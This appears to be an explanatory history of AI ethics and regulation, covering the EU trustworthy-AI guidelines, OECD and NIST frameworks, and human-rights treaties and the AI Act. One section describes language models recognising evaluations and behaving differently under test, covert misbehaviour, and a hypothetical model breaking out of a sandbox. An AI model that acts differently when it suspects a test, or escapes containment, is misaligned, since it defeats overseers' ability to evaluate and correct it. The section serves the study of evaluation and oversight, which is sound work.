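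More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. Loi and his co-authors objected that the group had given no scientific basis for section 5.5, and that including hypothetical harms could make the whole document less respectable. They were right about the missing evidence, since the footnotes on these dangers cited no research, although Bostrom, Russell and others had published plenty by then. However, their demand is hard to meet because, as the group's members had explained, nobody can calculate the probability of a very rare event with scientific methods. The members wanted research partly for that reason.

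CEC European Managers' *CEC contribution to AI ethical guidelines* (2019) also criticised the "speculative long-term concerns". The managers' confederation rejected the idea that machines could become conscious or deserve rights, saying it was contrary to a human-centred approach. This objection does not address the concern about self-improving AI, but the expert group's members had put that concern in the same short passage as conscious machines, which made it easy for critics to dismiss everything together.

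The summary of CSER's *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* (2019) is about methods, rather than the long defence of the passage that CSER might have been expected to give. The methods include learning from the cybersecurity community, exploring different degrees of openness and promoting a culture of responsibility. Most of them would be useful whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

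### What became of it

The final guidelines still contain a short paragraph on long-term risks, headed "Potential longer-term concerns", although Klöver and Fanta reported that the section had "disappeared completely". In this paragraph, the members advise taking such concerns into account because unlikely events can have a large impact. They also call for regular assessments of the subject but do not say who should carry them out.

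In the final text, the members dropped their explanation of how self-improvement could undo a designer's work and their recommendation to spend money on reducing the uncertainty. They mentioned general AI and superintelligence only in a footnote, where they wrote that some people would give these as examples of long-term concerns but many others consider them unrealistic. They did not explain what the experts disagreed about. They also moved all five concerns from the chapter on principles to a closing section of examples, after the checklist for developers.

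According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum were the members who threatened to leave if the long-term concerns stayed in. Both had co-authored AI4People, the project that brought the Asilomar principles into the draft. Metzinger blamed industry for much of what was wrong with the guidelines, but industry influence does not explain this dispute well. Smuha adds that opinions about general AI often did not follow the lines between business, academia and civil society. She says that members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks, but disagreed about whether general AI was one of them.

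The expert group included people who worried about misaligned AI. They had nine months to make their case and the right to publish a dissent, but they could not persuade enough of the other experts.

The members still addressed part of the danger, but in less speculative language. They had written in the draft that AI systems with more autonomy need more testing and stricter governance, and they kept a version of this rule in April. It applies to a factory robot today and would apply to a much more capable agent later, and people can accept it without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible.

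### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. They held workshops and, as Klöver and Fanta report, drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and AI systems that operate in disguise.

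Metzinger told them that industry representatives then pushed to remove the term from the document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave a similar account and singled out the head of Digitaleurope, a lobbying association whose members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. The four subjects were already "critical concerns" in the December draft and had become "examples" of critical concerns by April.

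The change of name mattered because a red line and a concern lead to different decisions. If a city wanted to score its residents' general behaviour and the guidelines contained a red line against it, the city would have to drop the project or openly defy them. If the guidelines listed only a concern, the city could document the benefits, add some safeguards and go ahead.

Metzinger overstated the case when he concluded that the guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. As Smuha points out, the members wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off against other goals. If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". But the members left developers to judge whether an acceptable trade-off existed, and a company with a product to sell has an obvious reason to decide that one does.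 Pachl and Metzinger both wanted binding law for this reason, and the AI Act later banned some of the uses on the original list.

### Four principles and seven requirements

In December, the members had defined trustworthy AI as having an "ethical purpose", which included obeying the law, and technical robustness. Several commenters thought this blurred the difference between a legal duty and a moral one. In the final text, the members made being lawful, ethical and robust three separate requirements, so a company cannot make up for breaking the law by doing well on ethics.

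The group also reduced the five principles to four by dropping "do good", which left respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Smuha says that on this subject, too, members' views often did not follow the usual divisions. Dropping the principle made the guidelines more practical, because almost any company can claim that its product does some good, whereas an inspector can check whether it has met a duty to prevent particular harms.

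The ten requirements in the draft became seven, mostly because the members merged those that overlapped:

| Final requirement | Counterpart in the draft | What it asks of developers and users |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight; respect for human autonomy | Let people make informed decisions and keep them able to intervene |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety | Make the system accurate and secure, with a plan for failures |
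| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance | Protect personal data, check its quality and control access |
| Transparency | Transparency | Keep decisions traceable, explain them, and tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all | Avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Consider effects on society, democracy and the environment |
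| Accountability | Accountability | Allow audits, report negative effects and offer redress |

The guidelines give developers a list of questions for checking each requirement. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans. The requirement of transparency, which follows from the principle of explicability, includes questions about how far people can understand the system's decisions. If the bank's most accurate model is also the hardest to explain, the requirements conflict. Commenters had asked for help with such cases, and the members added a section on trade-offs, telling developers to reason about them openly and document their choices, but not how much accuracy to give up for a clear explanation.

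### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger published his verdict on the guidelines in a newspaper as soon as they came out. In the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said they ignored long-term risks. He was not proud of the compromise but considered it the best in the world, since the United States and China had nothing comparable. More broadly, he accused companies of organising ethical debates to delay laws that would disrupt their business.

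Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on some passages near the end, but these did not get into the final version. He quoted Metzinger's judgment that the group had anchored its work well in European values but had destroyed its substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Häggström's support adds little independent evidence, because he was on Metzinger's side in the drafting dispute. Lack of time may also explain the missing case studies. Smuha says the members had planned to try out their checklist on a few real uses of AI before publishing it, but ran out of time.

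The best evidence for deliberate delay concerns the group's second task, its recommendations on policy and law. Klöver and Fanta reported that the members stopped this work in November 2018 because they feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, had no reason to object to the interruption.

Smuha answers that critics were wrong to blame the expert group for the guidelines being voluntary, because the Commission had asked for a non-binding document and expert groups have no power to make law. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and the Commission had never promised to refrain from passing new ones. The group's members set up a small legal task force to remove any suggestion that ethics could replace regulation. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the group's recommendations urged the EU to consider binding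 rules on the critical concerns, along with mandatory audits and advance oversight for AI that could significantly affect people's lives.

The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the guidelines, so if companies hoped the guidelines would prevent a law, they failed. The guidelines may still have delayed the proposal, but the members' work may equally have helped officials to write it, and nobody can say when it would have come without them. The accusation of ethics washing is therefore better supported as a claim about what some companies wanted than about what the guidelines achieved.

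The legal scholar Elettra Bietti took up the wider argument in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She accepted that technology companies misuse the language of ethics and that their ethics boards can be worthless, but she warned against "ethics bashing", in which critics treat moral philosophy itself as a public relations exercise or as a rival to political action. In her view, people need moral reasoning to explain why a practice is wrong and what a law should protect.

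Metzinger's later complaints fit this defence surprisingly well. In April 2020 he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, reviewed the Commission's plans for AI legislation in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They welcomed the proposal to check high-risk systems before sale, but objected that the Commission had ignored most of the group's advice, including a proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics, and had left out autonomous weapons. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". By then they thought the Commission's policy contained too little ethics, and they wanted independent people to supply more.

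### Trust as a selling point

The Commission's interest in ethics was also commercial. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence hoped to use ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI". The reasoning was that people will not use AI they distrust, so trustworthy systems should sell better and spread faster. Europe was behind the United States and China in the technology, but could compete by offering AI that people had more reason to trust.

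In 2019 Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that a robust, reliable system just makes an unethical government more effective at behaving unethically. He saw the talk of trust as decoration for an investment strategy. In their final text, the group's members partly answered the philosophical objection by explaining that trustworthiness also concerns the people and organisations behind a system. The charge about markets reveals less than it seems to, because the members had stated the commercial aim on the first pages of their draft.

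He later spoke more favorably of the strategy. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview in the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European idea exactly right and said that ethically trustworthy technology could put Europe ahead again. He still accused large companies of wanting only voluntary commitments and of threatening to leave Europe if governments regulated them. So he no longer seemed to object to selling trustworthy AI, as long as companies were actually required to make it.

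The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank that favours lighter regulation, argued that the group had put its priorities in the wrong order. It said Europe would have little influence over the world's AI ethics unless it first led in developing and using AI, and that a negative tone could discourage students from entering the field. The group's members had already conceded much of this, writing that Europe could spread its ethical approach only if it was competitive. The EU's data protection law is a partial counterexample because, as Smuha notes, countries outside Europe have copied it, even though most of the largest internet companies are American.

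That law applies to foreign companies when they handle the data of people in Europe, and commenters on the draft wanted something similar for AI. They thought the group's original slogan, "Trustworthy AI made in Europe", was too narrow, because a system can harm a European wherever its developers work. So the group widened its aim to cover all AI in Europe. This weakened the European brand, but it protected more people and removed a possible disadvantage for European companies, which would otherwise have had to meet standards their foreign competitors could ignore.

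A brand also depends on buyers recognising it. If any company can call its AI trustworthy after filling in its own questionnaire, a careless developer gets the same label as a careful one that pays for extra testing. The commercial argument for trust is therefore also an argument for outside checks, and eventually for the binding rules that many companies hoped to avoid. In June 2019 the Commission began inviting organisations to try out the group's checklist.

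## How trustworthiness became requirements and tests, from 2019

On 22 May 2019, six weeks after the European guidelines came out, ministers from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first AI standard agreed between governments. A group of more than 50 experts had done the preparatory work in four meetings. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for trustworthy AI, covering inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. It also advises governments on matters such as research funding and training. In June the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it. By May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union.

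Governments could sign up easily because the OECD Recommendation is not legally binding and leaves much open. For example, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, and developers should explain how a system reached its output "where feasible and useful". The Recommendation's definition of an AI system has had more practical effect. EU lawmakers based the AI Act's definition closely on it, and a definition can determine which software a law covers.

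Ministers revised the OECD's text in 2024, adding misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability. They also wanted people to be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is close to the concern about loss of control, but the text does not address whether an off switch would work on a system with a reason to resist it, a question the early writers on superintelligence had raised.

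### Checklists and certificates

The European expert group finished testing its checklist at the end of 2019, with help from more than 350 organisations, and published the final version in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). A team building an AI system answers questions on each of the seven European requirements, such as whether people can stop the system safely. An online version shows how well the team has done on each requirement and suggests improvements.

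ALTAI has no pass mark, and nobody checks the answers. It can still help a conscientious team notice a question it had missed. A careless team will probably rate itself too highly, because the carelessness that caused the system's faults also affects the team's answers.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which had set up a joint committee on AI in 2017, went further towards outside checks. In a 2020 technical report, the committee defined trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. In December 2023 it published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. An organisation that follows the standard must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation.

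The certificate covers the organisation's management, not its products. A bank could hold one and still use a poor lending model, as long as it had assessed the model by its own documented process and accepted the result. Certification is therefore better evidence that someone is responsible for problems than that no problems exist.

### The American framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, wrote the most detailed of these procedures after Congress ordered one in a 2020 law. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any industry. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, several of them with definitions borrowed from ISO. The last column of this table applies them to a model that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to see first:

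| Characteristic | Meaning | A possible check on the hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It does its intended job consistently | How many seriously ill patients does it flag? |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | What happens if a blood pressure reading is missing? |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events | Can someone change a score by tampering with a record? |
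| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs | Is there a log of each score and who acted on it? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it works and what an output means | Can a nurse find out why a patient scored highly? |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal data | Can an outsider use it to work out someone's medical history? |
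| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination | Does it miss more patients in some groups than in others? |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. It says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, but it also tells organisations to balance the characteristics against each other. The first claim makes this advice harder to follow, because giving up some accuracy for more privacy would then make a system more trustworthy only if privacy was the weaker of the two.

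NIST divides the work into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible. Under "map", it works out what the system is for and whom it could harm. Staff then "measure" those risks and "manage" them, by fixing, accepting or avoiding each one. Organisations can choose among the actions and repeat them as circumstances change, and NIST stresses that the actions are not a checklist.

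NIST left the limit on acceptable risk to laws, industry rules and, where neither exists, the organisation building or using the system. Its firmest advice is that when a system poses unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, organisations should safely stop building and using it until they can control the risks well enough. A laboratory that followed this advice would have to stop if it believed its next model could cause a catastrophe, but it would make that judgement itself.

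### A triage model, step by step

Suppose the hospital's emergency department sees 10,000 patients a year, of whom 500 deteriorate dangerously within a day. A company offers a model that scores patients on arrival. The figures are invented, but the steps follow NIST's.

The hospital starts with governance, deciding who can approve the model, who can switch it off and how much risk it will tolerate. NIST makes an organisation's executive leadership responsible for such decisions, so the chief executive cannot leave them to the software team.

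Next, staff map the model's purpose and the people it could affect. Choosing what the model should predict may matter more than any later decision. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined a type of software that American health systems applied to millions of patients. Its designers had it predict future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, black patients got lower scores. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise black patients' share of those selected for extra help from about 18% to 47%. The software predicted costs well, so testing its accuracy at that task would not have revealed the problem.

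The hospital then measures how the model performs at different thresholds:

| | Flag scores of 20 or more | Flag scores of 40 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate and get a flag | 450 of 500 (90%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |
| Patients who deteriorate without a flag | 50 | 125 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 760 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 33% |

The lower threshold catches 75 more patients and causes 1,140 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra patient. It is the better choice if missing a patient is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. No test can show whether that is true, because it depends on how much a delay harms the other people in the waiting room, how soon nurses start to ignore the flags, and how the hospital weighs a rare death against many small harms. NIST says people should use their judgment to choose both the measures and the thresholds.

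An average can also hide poor performance for one group. Suppose 70 of the 500 patients who deteriorate speak little English, and at the lower threshold the model flags 52 of them (74%), compared with 398 of the other 430 (93%). Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but with only 70 patients, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 85%. The hospital must decide whether to act now or collect more data first.

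It also faces trade-offs. A simple points system that any nurse can follow might raise as many false alarms as the model but flag only 84% of the patients who deteriorate, which is 30 fewer a year. Nurses might notice more of the simple system's mistakes, however. Privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are scarce, which could hurt the group of 70 most. NIST says measurement can reveal such a trade-off but cannot settle it, because the choice depends on values.

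To manage the remaining risks, the hospital might use the lower threshold, have a nurse assess every patient who needs an interpreter whatever the score, and switch the model off if it flags fewer than 85% of the patients who deteriorate. It would also record the risks it had accepted and give patients a way to report problems. Choosing 85% is another judgment, and the affected patients may have no say in it. NIST recommends consulting affected communities about these assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which lets the hospital decide how much consultation is necessary.

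### What the United States did with the framework

The Trump administration kept the framework, but in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The most obvious target is a part of "govern" that calls for diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. The instruction does not mention the separate requirement to measure fairness and bias. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks, along with national security evaluations and tests of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The revision is somewhat at odds with the OECD's 2024 revision, which the United States had helped to adopt and which added misinformation and the environment.

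The framework is still voluntary, but other rules give it some force. In a 2026 talk on NIST's AI work, Schlenoff described plans to help federal agencies use it to carry out the White House budget office's instructions on AI. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a possible defence if they substantially comply with NIST's companion guide to generative AI. That guide, published in 2024, comes from the trustworthiness tradition, but one of the 12 risks it lists is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which could cause mass death.

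NIST has also begun to grade models itself. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency would use exclusive data to assess models' performance in selected areas. Because developers cannot train a model on answers they have never seen, high scores should be more meaningful.

NIST's vocabulary is changing too. In November 2026 it released a draft guide to attacks on what it calls "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems (NIST, 2026). An earlier edition belonged to a series named Trustworthy and Responsible AI. The draft is for people who build, deploy and evaluate such systems, including agents. NIST does not reserve "Super Intelligence" for machines that far exceed human ability, so the new label is not evidence that the agency has adopted Bostrom's concerns.

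### Claims that outsiders can check

A patient cannot easily tell whether the hospital did any of this well. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) addressed that problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, three years before NIST's framework came out. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough for evidence to show whether they are probably true. An auditor could test the claim "Our model flags at least 85% of patients who deteriorate, whatever language they speak", but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test.

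Many of the 59 authors came from the existential-risk field. Two of the five lead authors worked at CSER, and Dafoe and several colleagues were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Others came from Google, Intel and universities. The paper is mostly about bias, privacy, security and accidents, but it also covers how a developer could verify that its competitors were not cutting corners, which is the problem in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. An appendix covers the same question for arms control between countries.

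The language of trust let these researchers work on racing with people who had other worries. It would be unfair to call it a disguise, because an audit can serve both purposes and nobody has to believe in superintelligence to want one. Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, some of which companies and governments have since taken up:

| Type | Mechanism | Progress since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
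| Institutional | Audits by outsiders | Independent groups test some leading models; New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools |
| Institutional | Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws | Routine at leading laboratories |
| Institutional | Rewards for finding bias or safety problems | Twitter ran a bias contest in 2021; Anthropic and OpenAI have offered money for ways around their safeguards |
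| Institutional | Sharing incidents | A public database exists; the AI Act makes developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents |
| Software | Audit trails | The AI Act includes automatic logging among its duties for high-risk systems |
| Software | Interpretability, or understanding a model's inner workings | Much more research, but no full explanation of a leading model |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | In use in some consumer products |
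| Hardware | Secure chips for AI | Nvidia built protected computing into its H100 chips |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | The AI Act uses training computation to identify models with systemic risk |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | The United States began a national pilot in 2024 |

The recommendations probably did not cause most of this progress. Red teaming was already standard in computer security, and chip companies had commercial reasons to protect customers' data. OpenAI's promise to adopt several of the recommendations is the clearest sign of direct influence.

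Some of the mechanisms make claims checkable in ways that a questionnaire cannot. Differential privacy, for instance, adds random noise to data so that analysts can study a group without learning much about any one person. Brundage and colleagues explain it with a survey. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second flip decides the answer. If p is the share of people who would honestly say yes, the expected share of yes answers is p/2 + 1/4. When 40% answer yes, the researcher can estimate that p is about 30%, but any individual can still say that the coin decided their answer.

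Secure hardware can protect data and models even if an intruder gets into the rest of the computer. In one test that Brundage and colleagues cite, training an image classifier inside a protected area took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. Measuring computing power could also expose secret work. If a company has far more computing power than its audited project used, an auditor can ask what the rest was for. This would especially help someone worried about an undisclosed project to build a dangerous system.

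Brundage and colleagues recognised that narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, though people usually care more about the broad ones. An auditor can confirm the 85% figure, but not that the model is "safe" in every sense a patient might mean. A company may therefore prove many narrow claims and leave the public to infer a broad one. Brundage and colleagues also wanted regulation, because people might never demand the evidence and those harmed by a false claim might lack the power to do anything about it.

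### Trust or reliance

Brundage and colleagues used "trust" to mean confidence in a developer's claims. Much of the debate over trustworthy AI, however, is about trust in the machine itself. *In AI We Trust* (2020), by the philosopher Mark Ryan, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan considered three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what you need. On the affective account, you also expect them to act out of goodwill towards you, and on the normative account you hold them responsible for doing what they should. He argued that AI can meet only the rational standard, which he considered mere reliance.

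A patient whom the triage model misses may feel betrayed by the hospital, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by the software, which owed her nothing. Ryan feared that calling AI trustworthy would let the people who build and use it shift their responsibility onto a machine. Metzinger had made a similar complaint about the European guidelines.

Ryan's opponents think he defines trust too narrowly. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), argued that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning it. A climber can trust a rope in this sense, and feel something like betrayal when it snaps. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò argued similarly about medical AI in *Trust does not need to be human* (2021), linking trust to a doctor's willingness to rely on a system without constantly monitoring it. Simion and Kelp, in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), argued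 that a system's function creates standards it ought to meet, so it can be trustworthy without having feelings.

People do say that they trust a rope or a bridge, which supports the critics. Ryan's practical warning still holds even if he is wrong about the word, but it applies better to advertising than to the main policy documents. NIST holds executives responsible, and the OECD addresses its demands to the people and organisations that develop and operate AI. If Nguyen is right that trust means no longer asking questions, a label that increases trust may also make nurses less likely to notice the model's mistakes. Regulators should want people to trust a system only as far as the evidence supports, and to keep checking where errors are serious.

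### When a model can recognise a test

Checklists and audits assume that a system behaves in use much as it did under test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars broke this assumption, because their software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU later made road tests compulsory. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, because its training data contain many descriptions of tests.

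A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a problem only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it can. In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI altered models' reasoning to make them more or less aware of being tested, and found that greater awareness reduced covert misbehaviour and lower awareness increased it.

An evaluation can reveal much less if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 trials and sees no misbehaviour. If every trial is informative, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of them, and she cannot assume that it would behave the same way otherwise, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. She can then rule out only rates above about 7%. Even that may be optimistic, because a model might recognise a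 test without giving any sign of it.

Better scores also become harder to interpret. Suppose a developer tests whether its models will break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox. The old model does so in 30% of trials and the new one in 5%, but the new one says more often that it may be in a test. The improvement could reflect safer behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. If a third model scored almost as well but voiced this suspicion less often, test recognition would probably not explain the whole improvement.

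The hospital's triage model does not have this problem, because it receives the same kinds of measurements in a test as on a busy night and cannot tell them apart. Its performance may still decline as patients and equipment change, which is why NIST warns that laboratory results can differ from results in real use and recommends monitoring systems after deployment. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure.

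Monitoring works well when errors are frequent and none of them is catastrophic. A hospital, for example, can notice within months that its model has started to miss patients, and switch it off. For a very capable agent, the most serious failure might happen only once, in a situation that no test had reproduced, and monitoring would help only if someone could still intervene. A clean test record is therefore a weak reason to give such an agent access to critical systems. Operators can rely less on that record by limiting the agent's permissions and requiring a person to approve irreversible actions, so that a failure does less damage even if every test was misleading.

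## Human rights in AI treaties and laws, from 2018

On 16 May 2018, a month before the European Commission appointed its expert group, Amnesty International and the digital rights organisation Access Now launched a declaration on discrimination by machine-learning systems. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation had already endorsed it, according to Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018). Without objecting to talk about ethics, the drafters pointed out that international human rights law already provided a binding framework. That law prohibits discrimination, makes states responsible for preventing it and entitles victims to a remedy.

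The Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, sets out separate duties for states and companies. States should investigate a system before they buy it, test it regularly, disclose where they use it and pass binding laws against discrimination by companies. In high-risk settings they should not use "black box" systems that nobody can properly scrutinise. Companies should look for possible discrimination, act to prevent it and publish what they find. If a company cannot reduce the danger enough, it should not deploy the system.

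Under these rules, American courts would probably have had to stop using COMPAS, because Northpointe kept its formula secret. But the declaration would not have settled the dispute over whether the scores were fair. Its definition of discrimination, taken from international law, covers any distinction on grounds such as race that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing equal enjoyment of rights. ProPublica could have cited the unequal error rates as such an effect, and Northpointe could have replied that equalising them would require treating defendants differently by race.

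The declaration is only a statement by campaigners, and companies can ignore it as easily as ethics guidelines. Its legal force comes entirely from the treaties it cites, which mostly bind states.

### Two documents without legal force

In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI. In the preamble, UNESCO called for research and innovation that "anchor AI technologies in human rights and fundamental freedoms". A UNESCO leaflet about the text, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, also describes the text's principles as promoting trustworthiness in all AI systems, so the Recommendation belongs to both the human rights and trustworthiness traditions.

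The Recommendation is firmer than the European guidelines on some subjects that Metzinger had wanted as red lines. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* highlights the Recommendation's explicit bans on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But the bans are not legally binding. China, which watches its citizens more closely than most countries, adopted the same text, so governments could evidently agree to the words without agreeing on what counts as mass surveillance.

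The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It listed five protections: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Its name recalled the first ten amendments to the US Constitution, but unlike those amendments, people could not enforce it in court.

Some of the Blueprint's ideas briefly became rules for the government itself. President Biden cited it in an executive order on AI in October 2023. The following March, his budget office told federal agencies to test AI that affected people's rights, notify people whom it harmed and give them a way to appeal. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His budget office then replaced the instructions with its own, which still require testing, impact assessments, human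 oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI.

The Blueprint lost its official status, but several of its safeguards survived in administrative rules that any president can rewrite. Outside the federal government, protection depends on where a person lives and what the AI is used for. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes the American system as fragmented among federal agencies and states.

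### The first AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and that countries outside Europe can join.

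Countries that join must make sure activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They commit to principles such as transparency, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to challenge the system's decisions. Governments must also have a procedure for assessing and reducing risks, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

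The treaty fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government chooses between applying the treaty's principles and obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures" that fit its purpose. This was a compromise with countries, including the United States, that did not want the treaty to bind private companies directly. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* includes declarations that Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the European Union will apply the obligations through its AI Act.

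The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore develop surveillance tools for its security services without answering to the treaty's oversight body, a conference of the member governments.

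The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

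By October 2026, the EU was still the only one of the treaty's 21 signatories to have ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, to which the EU does not belong. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Unless one does, the three member ratifications would have to come from signatories such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

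### How the AI Act sorts uses

The EU's own law already binds companies. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, divides AI systems into four levels according to how people use them:

| Level | Examples | Main legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition at work or school | Companies may not sell these systems and nobody may use them, with narrow exceptions |
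| High-risk | Exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring, AI in surgical robots | Duties before and after sale |
| Transparency only | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or with artificial content |
| Minimal | Spam filters, most video games | Almost no new duties |

A system can belong to more than one level. For instance, a chatbot that helps assess job applicants is subject to both the high-risk and the transparency rules. General-purpose models have separate rules that depend on what the model can do.

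Lawmakers weighed competing interests even in the prohibitions. The police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a kidnapping victim or prevent a terrorist attack, if a court or an independent authority approves. Lawmakers decided that these aims could justify scanning the faces of everyone who walks past.

In recital 27 of the Act, lawmakers called the risk-based approach the basis for "proportionate and effective" rules. They also recalled the seven principles in the expert group's 2019 guidelines, which they described as non-binding but wanted developers to apply where possible. Several of the group's requirements nevertheless became law for high-risk systems, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. The Act leaves environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes.

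### A housing benefit system, step by step

Suppose a company develops software that scores claims for housing benefit, and a city uses the scores to help decide which claims to refuse. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. The Act exempts systems that perform only minor tasks, such as sorting documents, but this software does not qualify because it profiles people.

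Al-Maamari cites an appliedAI Institute analysis of more than 100 AI systems. The analysts classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not tell where the other 40% belonged.

The company must first identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must check its data for bias and confirm that they represent the people who claim benefits. It has to write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give the city usable instructions and design the software so that staff can override or stop it. It also needs a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for doing all this consistently.

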